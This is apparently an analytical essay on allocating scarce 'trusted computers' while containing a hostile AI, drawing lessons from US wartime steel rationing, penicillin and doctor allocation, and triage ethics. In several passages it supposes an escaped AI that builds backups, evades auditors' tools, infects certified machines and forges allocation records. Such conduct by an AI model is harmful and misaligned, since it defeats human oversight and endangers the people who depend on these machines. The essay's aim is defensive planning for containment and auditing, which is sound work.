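| 1 | 80 | −20 |
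| 3 | 90 | −45 |
| 5 | 100 | −50 |
| 6 | 105 | −45 |
| 9 | 120 | 0 |
| 12 | 135 | +90 |

The number in use passes 100 in week six, but by then the authority has lost 50 machine-weeks of work, which it does not make up until the end of week nine. If it instead returned the 20 machines to ordinary use after four weeks, it would have 120 in use from week five and would recover the loss during week seven, but the stock would stop growing.

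The growth would eventually slow in any case. If certificates expire after 60 days, auditors who clear 5 machines a week can keep only about 43 certified, and the number in use levels off at about 123. The plan also assumes there are uncertified machines worth checking and auditors free to check them.

Whether the authority should accept the delay depends on when the machines matter most. Suppose that defeat would kill 300 million people and that the number of machines in use at one decisive moment determines the result. If that moment comes in week one, having 80 machines instead of 100 adds about 3.6 million expected deaths. If it comes in week nine, having 120 prevents about 2 million. If those are the only two possibilities, the investment is worthwhile only when the chance that the moment comes in week one is below about 36 percent.

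The delay is therefore most dangerous just after a capable AI escapes, when responders may have only days to cut it off before it builds backups. It is also too long for a city without drinking water, whose residents cannot wait until week six for a larger stock. If containment needs a minimum number of machines, the delay could end it altogether. With a minimum of 60, for example, taking 20 machines from a stock of 70 would leave too few to continue.

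The investment looks much better once responders have cut off the AI and the most urgent services are running. Gruetzemacher would keep each containment measure in place until responders have verified that the AI is neutralized, so the emergency could last many months. Compared with that, nine weeks is a short wait for a larger stock. The authority could start with fewer than 20 machines, taking them from the uses where they save the fewest lives. If auditors' output falls in proportion, a smaller program breaks even in the same nine weeks and puts fewer people at risk in the meantime.

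## How the United States divided scarce materials in the Second World War

Between 1940 and 1943 the United States divided scarce materials first by strict priority and later by fixed allotments. Under the priority system, each war order carried a rating, and suppliers had to fill the highest-rated orders first. That system had broken down by the spring of 1942, and the government later replaced much of it with fixed quantities of steel, copper and aluminum for each claimant. Meanwhile, officials argued about how much the armed forces could sensibly demand, who should decide, and who would represent civilians.

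### How priority ratings lost their meaning

As the country rearmed, the Army-Navy Munitions Board and other agencies rated contracts by their importance to the war effort. The original scale had three letters, A, B and C, each divided into ten grades (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996, *The Paradox of Planning*). Manufacturers had to complete A-1 orders before A-2 orders, and so on down the scale, so tanks came before household appliances.

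Officials had little reason to give anything a low rating, because nobody could blame them if a project they had rated A-1, the top rating, was late. Prime contractors, the companies that dealt directly with the government, could also rate their orders to suppliers, and they too tended to choose A-1. The rating soon became only a "hunting license", which let its holder look for materials but did not guarantee any.

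In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j. Later they added higher ratings, until the scale ran from AAA down to A-4. Each new top grade separated the most urgent orders from the rest for a while, but every contractor could then ask for it. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the last version of the scale lasted only because raw materials were plentiful by then.

The main fault was that a rating gave an order a place in the queue without limiting the total quantity ordered, and a better scale would not have fixed that. Suppose, with invented figures, that a steel mill can roll 100 tons a month and has A-1 orders for 150. With finer grades the mill would know which 50 tons to leave out, but that would not help the shipyard that was counting on the steel and had already hired its welders and bought its engines. HistoryNet mentions aircraft without spark plugs and warships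 without watertight hatches, each of which tied up good material because a small part was missing.

In January 1942 President Roosevelt created the War Production Board and put Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive, in charge of it. Nelson soon let the Army and Navy order munitions without the board's prior approval. He may have had little choice, because the board had no staff able to check so many contracts, but the Army and Navy could now order as much as they liked.

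C. W. Chambers, a staff member of the board's Planning Committee, reported to the committee, which advised Nelson, that manufacturers' stocks had grown since 1939 faster than their sales could justify (Civilian Production Administration, *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board*, 1946). He blamed the use of ratings without quantities, the armed services' misuse of their rating powers, and military loans that made it easier for contractors to hoard.

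In mid-1942 the board tried a replacement called the Production Requirements Plan. Manufacturers reported their contracts and stocks, and the board decided how much raw material each could buy. The forms took too long to process, and Time magazine later wrote that the plan had strangled itself in red tape. The board also couldn't tell whether a factory was making more parts than anyone needed.

Charles Hitch, who later wrote *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* with McKean, was one of the people who examined the alternatives. In September 1942 he recommended "vertical" allocation, in which the board would give materials to the agencies that ordered the finished products, and those agencies would pass the materials down to their contractors. Thomas Blaisdell, a member of the Planning Committee, voted for the idea but feared that the armed services would draw more than their share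 and that the board would lose track of how they used it.

### The feasibility dispute of 1942

No method of dividing materials could work if the government had ordered far more than the country could make. Robert Nathan, the economist who chaired the Planning Committee, and Simon Kuznets, who led its research staff, spent most of 1942 trying to work out how much the country could produce.

The committee started from the whole economy. In February it had an estimate that the United States could produce $40 billion of munitions and war construction in 1942, out of a national income of $105 to $110 billion, and $60 billion in 1943. By March the stated goals had reached $62.6 billion for 1942 and $110 billion for 1943. Nathan and Stacy May, the board's director of statistics, told Nelson that these goals seemed "wholly impossible". Agencies that pursued them anyway would build factories that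 had no materials to work with and fill warehouses with half-finished goods. Nathan and May suggested cutting the 1942 total to $42.6 billion, but admitted they could not defend the cuts they proposed for particular programs.

The goals were lowered but still exceeded what Kuznets thought the country could produce. In September he estimated that it would produce $45 to $47 billion of the $55 billion then planned for 1942. For 1943 he thought $75 to $80 billion was possible, against goals of about $97 billion once the shortfall from 1942 was added.

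In summarizing his analysis, the committee took seriously the case for setting goals too high. Large goals encourage an all-out effort and put pressure on the government to cut civilian production to the essential minimum. The committee accepted that such goals would do little harm if officials could keep the output of all the parts in balance. But factories were already ahead of schedule on easy items and behind on many hard ones. A program that committed every resource also left no reserve for emergencies. The committee wanted a body with the authority to weigh strategy, production and politics together, because each agency had been setting its own goals to suit itself.

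Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organization, was furious. According to the Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of a book about the dispute, he urged the board to reject the findings and suppress them. Nathan had Somervell's comments by September 17 and replied that the general had failed to see why a feasible total mattered. Somervell also objected that lower goals would mean recalculating the Army's whole supply program. But he admitted that the 1942 goals would probably be met about three months late, which Blaisdell took as a concession that they were too high.

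The War Production Board discussed the analysis on October 6. Two days later, Kuznets showed the Planning Committee the effects of a $75 billion limit for 1943. If aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies kept the $49 billion already planned for them, only $26 billion would remain for other programs, which then totaled $48 billion and would have to be cut by almost half. May added that physical shortages were also a reason for cuts, since copper was 26 percent short of requirements and aluminum 14 percent.

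On October 13 the board decided to tell the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, that their program could not be achieved, and to ask them to review it. Nelson wrote to them on October 19, putting the country's capacity at about $75 billion and proposing to move some deliveries into 1944. The civilians thus set the total, but they asked the officers to choose which deliveries could wait with the least damage to the war effort.

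The Joint Chiefs answered on November 26 with a program of $80.1 billion, down from $92.9 billion.

| Program for 1943 | Change, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | −3.7 |
| Army ground forces | −3.9 |
| Military construction | −1.0 |
| Lend-Lease supplies for allies | −2.0 |
| Navy | −3.0 |
| Miscellaneous | +0.8 |
| Total | −12.8 |

Kuznets welcomed the reduction but noticed that the items hardest to make had been cut relatively little. The aircraft program still required the country to triple its output of planes, and the merchant shipbuilding program had grown. The Hoover Institution's reviewer treats the outcome as a victory for the economists, while HistoryNet calls it a compromise. Compromise seems more accurate, because the new total was still about $5 billion above Nelson's figure and the board's resolution didn't create the joint body that the committee had asked for.

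The economists' estimate for 1943 had risen from $60 billion in March to at least $75 billion in September. The earlier figure used 1941 prices, which explains part of the difference, but the estimate was evidently rough. It was still accurate enough to show that $110 billion was out of reach. The March goals for munitions, excluding construction, had been $95 billion, and Landon-Lane and Rockoff report that actual munitions output in 1943 was $56.4 billion at constant prices. The comparison is inexact, and output might have been somewhat higher if the goals had not been lowered, but probably not by $39 billion.

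*The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) connects a key decision about the number of soldiers to the feasibility dispute. In December 1942 two of the committee's analysts calculated that the available ships could keep about 2.5 million troops overseas by the end of 1943. With forces for training and home defense, the Army would need 5.1 million people, but it planned to have 7.8 million. The other 2.7 million would be neither fighting nor making weapons. Kuznets and a colleague cautioned that there might be military reasons for a larger army. The analysts mainly wanted to ask whether keeping so many people idle was reasonable, and the committee sent their memorandum back for revision. An authority could similarly ask a headquarters that wants another trusted computer what the machine would do.

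### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

The War Production Board announced the new system, the Controlled Materials Plan, in November 1942. It was mainly the work of Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had come to the board from the Army-Navy Munitions Board. The board's official instructions, *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942), defined it as a way to balance the supply of steel, copper and aluminum with the demand for them.

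1. Each claimant agency calculated how much of the three metals its programs needed. It worked from a bill of materials for each product, which listed the metal that went into the product and the metal lost as scrap.
2. The board compared the total with the supply it expected.
3. Its Requirements Committee gave each agency an allotment for a fixed period.
4. The agency cut its programs to fit its allotment.
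5. It divided the allotment among its prime contractors and gave each a number that served as a ration ticket.
6. The contractors passed these numbers to their subcontractors, who sent them to the mills with their orders.
7. The mills filled the orders and reported their shipments to the board.

Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Manufacturers that sold common parts to many customers got their allotments directly from the board. Everything other than the three metals stayed under the priority system.

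An invented example shows how allotments differed from ratings. Suppose the Navy wants 1,000 patrol boats, each requiring 100 tons of steel. It requests 100,000 tons and receives 85,000, so it must either plan for 850 boats or design a boat that uses less steel. It assigns 85 boats and 8,500 tons to one shipyard. The yard uses 6,000 tons itself and passes an allotment of 2,500 tons to the company that makes its engines and fittings. The two firms together can order no more than 8,500 tons, however urgent they think their work is. Under the old rating system, the Navy could have given top ratings to all 1,000 boats, and its yards might have ended the quarter with 1,000 hulls and not enough steel to finish them.

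Landon-Lane and Rockoff give the real totals for carbon steel in the last quarter of 1943.

| Stage | Million short tons |
|---|---|
| Claimant agencies' stated requirements | 19.6 |
| Expected supply | 15.4 |
| Allotted to the agencies | 16.7 |
| Passed on to prime contractors | 15.9 |

The agencies asked for 27 percent more steel than the board expected the mills to make. Some of the excess came from ambitious plans and some from padding, since every agency expected the board to cut its request. The board then allotted about 9 percent more than the expected supply, possibly to keep pressure on the mills. This was workable partly because the agencies did not pass on everything they received. Some had exaggerated their needs, some had since reduced their programs, and some were keeping a reserve.

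The office that allocated certain aluminum parts for aircraft kept what one history of the plan calls a "double set of books". It overstated its requirements to the board, and when the board gave it less, it did not cut aircraft production. It took two quarters to bring the reported requirements into line with production. An allotment stops an agency from using more than its share, but the board needed people who understood aircraft factories to judge whether the share was too large.

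### Who controlled the allotments

The Requirements Committee had a member from each claimant agency and one from the State Department, but they did not decide by vote. The War Production Board's instructions defined a decision of the committee as a decision by its chairman, who was one of the board's vice chairmen. This avoided deadlock and made the choice of chairman very important to the armed services.

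Time's *Here Comes The Army* described Nelson and Somervell as rivals in an "old, inevitable wartime fight between military and civilian". The same fight took place within the board. Nelson had brought in Charles Wilson of General Electric to schedule production, while Eberstadt divided the materials. Time's *Business Struggle for Power* traced an open clash between Wilson and Eberstadt to a shortage of components that the Navy needed for escort ships, the Army for aviation fuel plants, and the synthetic rubber program for its factories. The head of the rubber program had to settle for 43.6 percent of what he wanted.

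In February 1943 Nelson moved seven of the board's divisions from Eberstadt to Wilson, and the Army and Navy protested. In *Production in U.S*, a newspaper report from that month, Nelson said he was fighting for his life against the services' demand to abolish the board. Landon-Lane and Rockoff write that Roosevelt then decided to replace Nelson with Bernard Baruch, who had run American war production in the First World War. Nelson heard about it and dismissed Eberstadt, by one account only hours before Roosevelt was to offer Baruch the job. Roosevelt did not want to side publicly with the military, so he kept Nelson.

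Eberstadt was therefore gone before his plan took effect. The board stayed under civilian leadership and kept dividing the metals, while the armed services kept placing the orders. Nelson later complained that controlling production by dividing metals came too late, because by the time an agency requested materials, it had already signed its contracts and the manufacturers were out looking for supplies.

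### A claimant for civilians

The plan's original instructions named seven claimant agencies, including the Office of Civilian Supply, which represented civilians. The others were the War Department, the Navy, the Maritime Commission, a unit for aircraft, and two agencies that supplied foreign countries. By August 1943 there were fourteen claimants, including the Department of Agriculture, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943).

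Nathan did not think this was enough. At a Planning Committee meeting on December 17, 1942, he argued that civilians needed an independent agency whose claims would rank equally with the military's. He deplored the lack of any concrete program for the civilian economy and doubted that the War Production Board, whose main job was to speed up war production, had the prestige to organize one. He also pointed out that nobody had the authority to check how well the armed forces used what they received and to cut their share if they used it badly.

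Blaisdell agreed that military interests tended to take as much as they could. But he thought that removing civilian supply from the board would weaken it, and that protecting civilians depended on appointing strong people within the board. The committee's executive director also thought that aggressive leadership of the existing office might be enough. Nathan's proposal failed, and in August 1943 the Office of Civilian Supply was still one of fourteen claimants.

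It is hard to say how much difference the Office of Civilian Supply made. By late 1942, Time reported, factories had gone most of a year without making a civilian car, refrigerator or washing machine, and Nelson said that civilian production had been cut about as far as it would be. Yet *Regulating the Flow of Materials*, a chapter of an official history, recounts that the government decided that September to ration gasoline nationwide, and that by the following spring it was also rationing shoes, meat and processed foods. The office may have prevented deeper cuts, but Nathan's complaints suggest that it could only argue for civilian needs and had no power to make the armed forces justify their demands.

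Civilian services did better when officials saw them as part of the war effort. Nathan wanted some industries, such as railroads and electric utilities, to have the same priority as the military for repair parts. He thought a carefully checked repair program would deserve the highest ratings, because plants that could not replace worn equipment would close more or less at random.

British officials seem to have avoided some of these quarrels. Kuznets thought they had done relatively well at fitting their production program to what was feasible. After several weeks in England in 1942, the Planning Committee's executive director reported that planners in the main production agency there paid attention to the programs of every government agency involved in war production. American officials also hoped to use British experience as a rough guide to how much a country at war must spend on maintaining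 its railroads. These Americans were unhappy with their own system and may have judged the British one too kindly.

### Whether the plan deserved its reputation

For decades, most historians credited the Controlled Materials Plan with rescuing American war production. Eliot Janeway, whose 1951 account was the most influential, wrote that the plan "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". He relied on annual figures, in which munitions output almost doubled between 1942 and 1943.

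Landon-Lane and Rockoff looked at monthly figures instead. The plan began on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, when munitions output was already at 86 percent of its wartime peak. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminum in October and steel in March 1944, and each later fell because there were fewer orders. The great shortage was largely over by the time the plan was fully working. Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilization to a gold rush, in which generous government contracts drew companies and workers into munitions.

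Defenders of the plan could argue that firms may have changed their behavior as soon as the board announced it. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think this unlikely, because few manufacturers trusted the board by then and the prospect of rationing would have encouraged them to hoard. Defenders could also argue that the plan prevented a collapse after 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff answer that an economy that has reached high output can usually maintain it, which is plausible but harder to test. Their statistical estimates of the plan's effect are positive for most kinds of munitions but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the evidence against a large benefit is stronger than the evidence against a modest one.

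*Industrial Mobilization*, a later history, makes a different criticism, that the whole effort was slow and inefficient and that output could have been even higher. If so, the long delay before the allotment system started may have reduced output significantly. Landon-Lane and Rockoff find a possible reason for the delay in Eberstadt's files on the plan, which are almost entirely about staffing. People who understood materials control and would move to Washington were evidently very hard to find.

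Some of the improvement later credited to the plan may also have come from the feasibility dispute. The Joint Chiefs cut their goals in November 1942, five months before anyone used an allotment number. Lower goals would have reduced the competition for metal under any system, though nobody has measured how much.

### What carries over to trusted computers

An authority that only ranked requests for trusted computers would probably see its ratings inflate as well. A hospital and a missile-warning center would each have good reasons to claim the top rating, and no official would want to refuse them. The United States still rates defense orders today, so officials might turn to ratings out of habit. Ratings can work when only a few orders need them. If most requests are urgent, the authority has to allot quantities instead, and their total cannot exceed the supply.

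The authority should also control whatever is scarcest. The Controlled Materials Plan covered three metals, while the Army, the Navy and the rubber program competed for components. If auditors run out before machines do, an allotment of 50 computers is of little use to an agency that has no auditors to check them. The authority should then allot auditor-days and let each claimant decide how many machines to have checked and how often.

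For computers, a useful equivalent of a bill of materials is a list of the tasks a claimant would perform with each machine and how the claimant would manage without it. Claimants will pad this list too, so the authority could compare similar organizations. A water company asking for ten computers would then have to explain why its neighbor runs the same number of pumping stations with two.

The wartime record also gives some support to training more auditors early. In 1942 experienced workers in American aircraft factories spent much of their time teaching inexperienced new hires, which held down output per hour. Productivity surged in 1943 and 1944, although new plants and long production runs explain much of the increase. But good pay could not produce competent auditors as quickly as it drew welders to shipyards, and it might attract people who would certify anything for money.

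The comparison also fails in other ways because steel supplies were regularly renewed. The mills made some 15 million tons every quarter, so the board could correct a bad allotment three months later. A country with 40,000 sealed computers in warehouses would get no such regular delivery, and it could not safely promise more computers than it had. If an authority with 100 computers over-allotted by the same margin as the board, it would promise about 109. If claimants gave up the same proportion as the steel agencies did, they would still try to use about 104, leaving about four allotments unfilled in the first week.

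Once a mill's steel was in a ship, no other claimant could have it, but a trusted computer can move from a network carrier to a power company when the first job is done. Allotments of computers should therefore expire after a few weeks, even though auditors may have to recheck the machines between users.

The greatest difference from steel is that a compromised computer with a valid certificate can attack everything connected to it, whereas a ton of steel sent to the wrong factory was only wasted. The authority would need a record of where each machine had gone and who had certified it, and the power to withdraw a whole batch overnight if one machine in it turned out to be infected. Claimants would then have to keep working through a sudden cut in their allotments, and the Controlled Materials Plan offers no model for that.

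The records would be vulnerable as well. The War Production Board depended on reports from agencies and mills, and it had to allow for exaggeration by people with ordinary motives, most of whom wanted to avoid prison. A hostile AI that gained access to the authority's files could invent requests, alter the count of available machines or issue false allotment numbers, and the threat of a fine would not deter it. The United States ran its wartime system largely on paper, and going back to paper tickets carried by hand would be slower but would make forgery from a distance much harder.

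The plan would also have to exist before the emergency. The board needed about eight months to go from an announcement to a compulsory system, even though its telephones worked and its staff were safe. An authority facing a hostile AI could not spend the first eight months recruiting. For the first few weeks, it might divide computing by a simple rule, such as fixed shares agreed in advance, and then introduce detailed allotments as its staff learned what each claimant could use.

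The civilian claimant's weakness in 1942 is poor evidence of how a government would act if civilian survival were at stake. Americans mostly gave up new cars, refrigerators and other goods they could live without, and the government did not generally have to choose between building tanks and supplying cities with drinking water. Penicillin and doctors were also scarce during the war, and dividing them between military and civilian use affected civilian survival much more directly.

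## How wartime penicillin and doctors were shared with civilians

For several years during the Second World War, there was too little penicillin to treat both wounded soldiers and sick civilians. The drug worked against many infections that the older sulfonamide drugs could not cure. Doctors were also scarce, and medical schools needed years to train more. The United States gave its armed forces first claim on penicillin and a large share of the doctors, and kept a smaller supply of each for civilians.

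### Who controlled penicillin

Albert Alexander, a policeman, was the first patient to receive the penicillin made at Oxford. He began to recover in February 1941 but died when the supply ran out. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* recounts that the British researchers then turned to American companies, which had made enough to treat one patient by March 1942 and ten more by June. Welch, who directed the antibiotics division of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the country probably did not have enough for a hundred patients in all of 1942.

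In 1942 and the first half of 1943, penicillin was still experimental, so researchers controlled it. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Penicillin and the American Public*, a committee of the National Research Council chose just 22 specialists to receive the drug during that period. They could use it only for certain infections, and only after sulfonamides had failed. In April 1943, an army hospital in Utah began the first American study of penicillin in war wounds. By August, 500 people had received the drug, nearly all of them soldiers.

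The War Production Board took over penicillin allocation in July 1943. It assigned the supply to the Army, the Navy and the Public Health Service, except for a portion set aside for research. Most civilians could get penicillin only from the research portion, which was meant for answering medical questions.

The military's exact share of penicillin in 1943 is hard to establish, partly because the government kept total output secret. That year, Time's *Medicine* column reported only that most of the supply went to the armed forces.

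### How Chester Keefer chose civilian patients

Chester Keefer, a Boston professor of medicine, chaired the committee that rationed the civilian supply of penicillin. A patient's doctor had to send him a full account of the case, and Keefer approved the drug only if other treatments had failed and the infection was one that penicillin was known to cure. He also collected the results, which helped doctors learn what the drug could do.

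In the summer of 1943, the father of a dying baby named Patricia called a New York newspaper. Time reported that an editor persuaded a War Production Board official to release some penicillin, and a car with a police escort delivered it. Patricia was much better the next morning. Requests then poured in to the board, the Army and the White House, and most applicants got nothing.

Marie Barker, a 19-year-old from Chicago with a heart infection, wrote to Eleanor Roosevelt that she was engaged to a soldier. Keefer's committee refused her penicillin because there was no evidence that it would work on her condition, and she died. Doctors later cured many heart infections with larger doses over longer periods, so the evidence may have been missing because penicillin had been too scarce to test that way. But in 1943, giving her a large enough dose would have taken penicillin from several patients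 whom doctors already knew how to save.

A woman in Baltimore asked President Roosevelt for penicillin for her husband and reminded him that she had two sons in the forces. She was asking the country to repay a sacrifice, which was not a criterion in Keefer's medical test. Her sons' service did not affect how sick her husband was or how useful he was to the war. An authority allocating trusted computers would probably receive similar appeals from towns that had lost many soldiers.

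Keefer's test was less neutral than it looked. According to the University of Pennsylvania's account, the research supply went to doctors treating the kinds of infection that interested the military. A civilian whose illness resembled a soldier's therefore had a better chance of getting penicillin than other civilians who were equally sick.

A. N. Richards, who headed the government's Committee on Medical Research, tried to limit what the public knew about penicillin because he thought it cruel to raise hopes that nobody could meet. The Office of War Information disagreed, arguing that informed citizens were more likely to support the war. The secrecy failed, and some newspapers printed instructions for making penicillin in a kitchen. If an authority were equally secretive about trusted computers, people might start certifying their own, with unreliable results.

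### How rising output ended the conflict

The War Production Board considered more than 175 companies, chose 21 to make penicillin, and gave them top priority for construction materials. At first the mold grew on the surface of liquid in flasks and trays, but later engineers learned to grow it throughout large, stirred tanks. Researchers also found strains that produced far more of the drug. The totals below come from the American Chemical Society and differ slightly from HistoryNet's figures for 1944 and 1945.

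| Year | U.S. output, in billions of units |
|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 |
| 1944 | 1,663 |
| 1945 | More than 6,800 |
| 1949 | 133,229 |

In May 1944, factories made 100 billion units of penicillin, nearly five times the output of all of 1943. That month the board began allowing limited sales to civilians through hospitals. Soon afterwards, Time's *Science* column reported that the civilian supply had doubled and that penicillin was going to 1,000 more hospitals. Keefer, in Boston, no longer had to judge every patient's case. In December he supplied hospital doctors with *Penicillin, indications, contra-indications, mode of administration and dosage for penicillin* (1944), four pages of guidance on when and how to use the drug.

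The growth in output mattered far more to civilians than their share of it. Even if the armed forces had taken nine tenths of the 1944 output, about 166 billion units would have remained for everyone else, nearly eight times the country's entire 1943 output.

Ordinary American pharmacies began selling penicillin on March 15, 1945, while the war was still going on. Britain, which made much less, took longer. In December 1945 a minister told Parliament that the forces still needed substantial amounts, although rising production was releasing more for civilians (Hansard, 1945). General sale began there in June 1946, after the war had ended. This timing suggests that production did more than victory to end the competition between soldiers and civilians.

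The government had a good reason to put penicillin factories first, because a new fermentation tank could produce more of the drug every week. Auditors can similarly increase the supply of trusted computers by using some to certify others. But the number of certified machines produced could grow eightyfold in a year only if most of the checking needed little human labor. If auditors must open every machine, growth will be closer to the pace of training doctors.

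### Gonorrhea and the wounded in North Africa

A much-repeated story about wartime penicillin, retold in *Triage in Medicine, Part I* (Iserson and Moskop, 2007), comes from Henry Beecher, an American anesthetist who served with the U.S. Army in the Mediterranean. According to Beecher, when the first shipment reached North Africa in 1943, American military doctors gave it to soldiers with gonorrhea, who could soon return to duty, instead of to soldiers with infected wounds.

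The best evidence for such a decision comes from James Howie, who was deputy director of army pathology at the War Office in 1943. In *Gonorrhoea a question of tactics* (1979), he wrote that several soldiers due to lead the invasion of Sicily had caught sulfonamide-resistant gonorrhea, and the British Army had to decide whether to use scarce penicillin on them.

Howard Florey, who had led the Oxford penicillin research, and the surgeon Hugh Cairns opposed using penicillin to treat gonorrhea. They argued that doctors already knew it cured the disease, so these cases would teach them nothing about treating burns or head wounds. They also warned that members of Parliament would ask why wounded men went without penicillin while others received it for an illness they had brought on themselves.

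General Leo Poole, the Army's director of pathology, asked Downing Street whether penicillin could be used to treat gonorrhea. The file came back with a note in green ink, which officials took to be Winston Churchill's, ordering them not to waste the drug and to use it "to the best military advantage." The note did not mention gonorrhea, and the officers argued about its meaning. Poole decided that it permitted treatment and told Florey and Cairns so, without reading them the note.

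Howie was writing from memory 36 years later, and nobody had traced the file. He reports that Florey confirmed in 1966 what Poole had told them. This supports the account, but we know of the confirmation only from Howie. His article is good evidence that Poole approved penicillin for these soldiers. It doesn't show how many doses they received or whether any wounded man died for lack of them.

The American version has weaker support. *The AMEDD Historian* (2023), a U.S. Army medical history newsletter, says that the Army's trials concentrated on infected wounds in mid-1943 and that by the spring of 1944 there was enough penicillin for almost every wound. Yet Army Service Forces' *ASF Monthly Report, Section 7, Health* (1943) lists chronic gonorrhea among the conditions in early trials, alongside infected fractures and burns, so American doctors gave some penicillin to gonorrhea patients while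 it was scarce. Neither publication describes a choice between wounded soldiers and gonorrhea patients in North Africa. Beecher may have known of an American decision that left few records, or he may have heard about the British one.

Any army had a strong military case for treating gonorrhea. The WW2 US Medical Research Centre's *Venereal Disease and Treatment during WW2* says that an average case kept an American soldier in hospital for 30 days in late 1943 but took 5 days to treat by mid-1944. If one million units of penicillin could cure ten such soldiers or treat one badly infected wound (these quantities are invented), curing the ten would give the army 250 extra days of service, while the wounded man might never fight again. But he might be the only one of the eleven whose life was in danger.

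### Treating people because they are useful or because they are in need

Iserson and Moskop trace the following rules that military doctors have used for triage, the sorting of patients when staff or supplies run short.

| Rule | Patients who go first |
|---|---|
| Dominique-Jean Larrey, French surgeon, 1812 | The most dangerously wounded, whatever their rank |
| John Wilson, British naval surgeon, 1846 | Urgent cases that treatment is likely to save |
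| A surgical manual of the First World War | Patients whom surgeons can save quickly, if one long operation would cost several other lives |
| A medical handbook of the same war | Patients who can soon return to duty |

The rules given by Larrey, Wilson and the surgical manual would often favor different patients, but all three base priority only on what treatment would do for the patients themselves. Under these rules, a general and a cook with the same wound have the same claim. The medical handbook, however, put the "conservation of manpower" ahead of the interests of the sick and wounded, so the cook's claim could depend on how badly the army needed cooks.

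Saving the most lives is different from favoring useful people. *Triage in a Pandemic* describes a team that can save either four accident victims or one very severely injured patient who would take up all its resources. The team can choose the four without asking what they do for a living. An authority likewise counts lives when it sends a trusted computer to the larger of two cities, but it judges people's usefulness if it prefers the smaller city because auditors live there.

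In *Triage and Equality*, Baker and Strosberg (1992) call the two approaches egalitarian and utilitarian, and argue that writers often confuse them. They say egalitarian triage is widespread and successful, even on the battlefield, while utilitarian triage has been sporadic and usually collapses once the public examines it. Florey and Cairns predicted such a collapse. Howie knew of no political trouble afterwards, but this hardly refutes Baker and Strosberg, because few people outside the War Office would have known of the decision.

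The theologian Paul Ramsey, who discussed Beecher's story in *The Patient as Person* (1970), accepted ranking people by usefulness only when a community has a single overriding purpose, as it might in a battle or a lifeboat. Otherwise he preferred a lottery or treating people in the order they arrive. A fight to keep a hostile AI from taking permanent control might meet his condition. The condition would be harder to meet once the AI was contained, because people could then reasonably disagree about how much more to give up to remove the last copies.

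Need and usefulness also last for different lengths of time. If an authority restores water to a neighborhood because auditors who live there are needed at work, the neighborhood loses its priority when the auditors finish or move away, even though the remaining residents still need water. An authority could reasonably use need to set the minimum that everyone receives and usefulness to decide who gets extra for a particular job. It would still have to say publicly which job justified the extra machines.

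### How the United States decided which doctors it could spare

In 1941 the federal government created the Procurement and Assignment Service to find doctors, dentists and veterinarians for the armed forces while leaving enough for civilians. As Army medicine expanded, the Surgeon General's office grew from 10 divisions to 40 by early 1942, and competing military and civilian demands for medical staff added to its work.

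The service relied on state and local committees of doctors, which judged whether each colleague was available or essential. A young surgeon in a large city practice would usually be easier to spare than a town's only doctor or a teacher whose subject a medical school could not cover without him. Doctors also had to meet the military's age and health limits. The service could not order anyone into uniform. Most doctors volunteered, some knowing that they might otherwise be drafted.

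The service used one doctor for every 1,500 people as its minimum for civilians. About 60,000 doctors entered the forces during the war, more than a third of those in active practice. Medical schools shortened their courses to three years by teaching through the summer, but a town that had just lost its doctor still faced a long wait for a new one.

An average can hide a severe local shortage. Suppose a state has 3 million people and 2,600 doctors. A ratio of one doctor per 1,500 people would let 600 doctors leave. Suppose half of them come from the city and half from the countryside.

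| | People | Doctors before | Doctors after | People per doctor after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1 million | 1,600 | 1,300 | 769 |
| Countryside | 2 million | 1,000 | 700 | 2,857 |
| Whole state | 3 million | 2,600 | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The state still meets the minimum exactly, but the countryside has only about half the doctors it should have. It was already short before any doctors left, so all 600 should have come from the city.

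Recruiting was uneven. Some rural states sent more doctors than their quotas required, while some states with large cities lagged behind theirs. War factories also drew workers to places that already had few doctors. Communities that ran short depended on older doctors who postponed retirement or returned to work. The service could encourage a doctor to move to such a community but could not compel him, and a doctor who moved to another state might need a new license.

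A country short of auditors could borrow the idea of local committees, because an AI laboratory or network carrier knows better than a ministry which of its engineers it can spare. It might also exaggerate its needs, so someone from outside should check its list of essential staff. A fixed ratio of auditors to people would be less useful than the ratio for doctors, because people can take small computers to an auditor elsewhere. A town needs its own auditor only if its machines are built into a power plant or waterworks.

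### Why auditors are harder to trust than doctors

In September 1943 the FDA began testing every lot of penicillin for strength, sterility and other properties, and accepted or rejected each one. This was the nearest wartime equivalent of certifying a machine. Certifying a machine is harder, however, because a hostile AI may design its intrusion to evade the auditor's tools. One wrongly certified machine can also infect many others, whereas a bad lot of penicillin harms only the patients who receive it.

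The testers can also have conflicts of interest. Welch resigned from the FDA in 1960, after a Senate inquiry revealed that he had earned more than $250,000 from medical journals that depended on the companies whose antibiotics his division certified. His case shows why an authority should ask who else is paying its auditors, though it did not show that the wartime tests were wrong.

Members of a local medical committee had often worked with the doctors they judged and could see how those doctors' patients fared. An authority recruiting auditors in an emergency might be choosing among strangers, and would have to check their records on computers that the AI could have altered. An infected machine might work perfectly for months before anyone suspected its auditor. An honest auditor could also be dangerous if the AI had deceived him or tampered with his equipment.

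Random rechecks would help against an auditor who passed many bad machines. In the earlier example of 200 auditors, each cleared 2.5 machines a day, or 75 in 30 days. If another auditor rechecked one machine in 20, chosen at random, the chance of rechecking at least one of those 75 would be 98 percent. But if an auditor passed only three infected machines, each destined for an important control room, there would be an 86 percent chance that none of them was rechecked.

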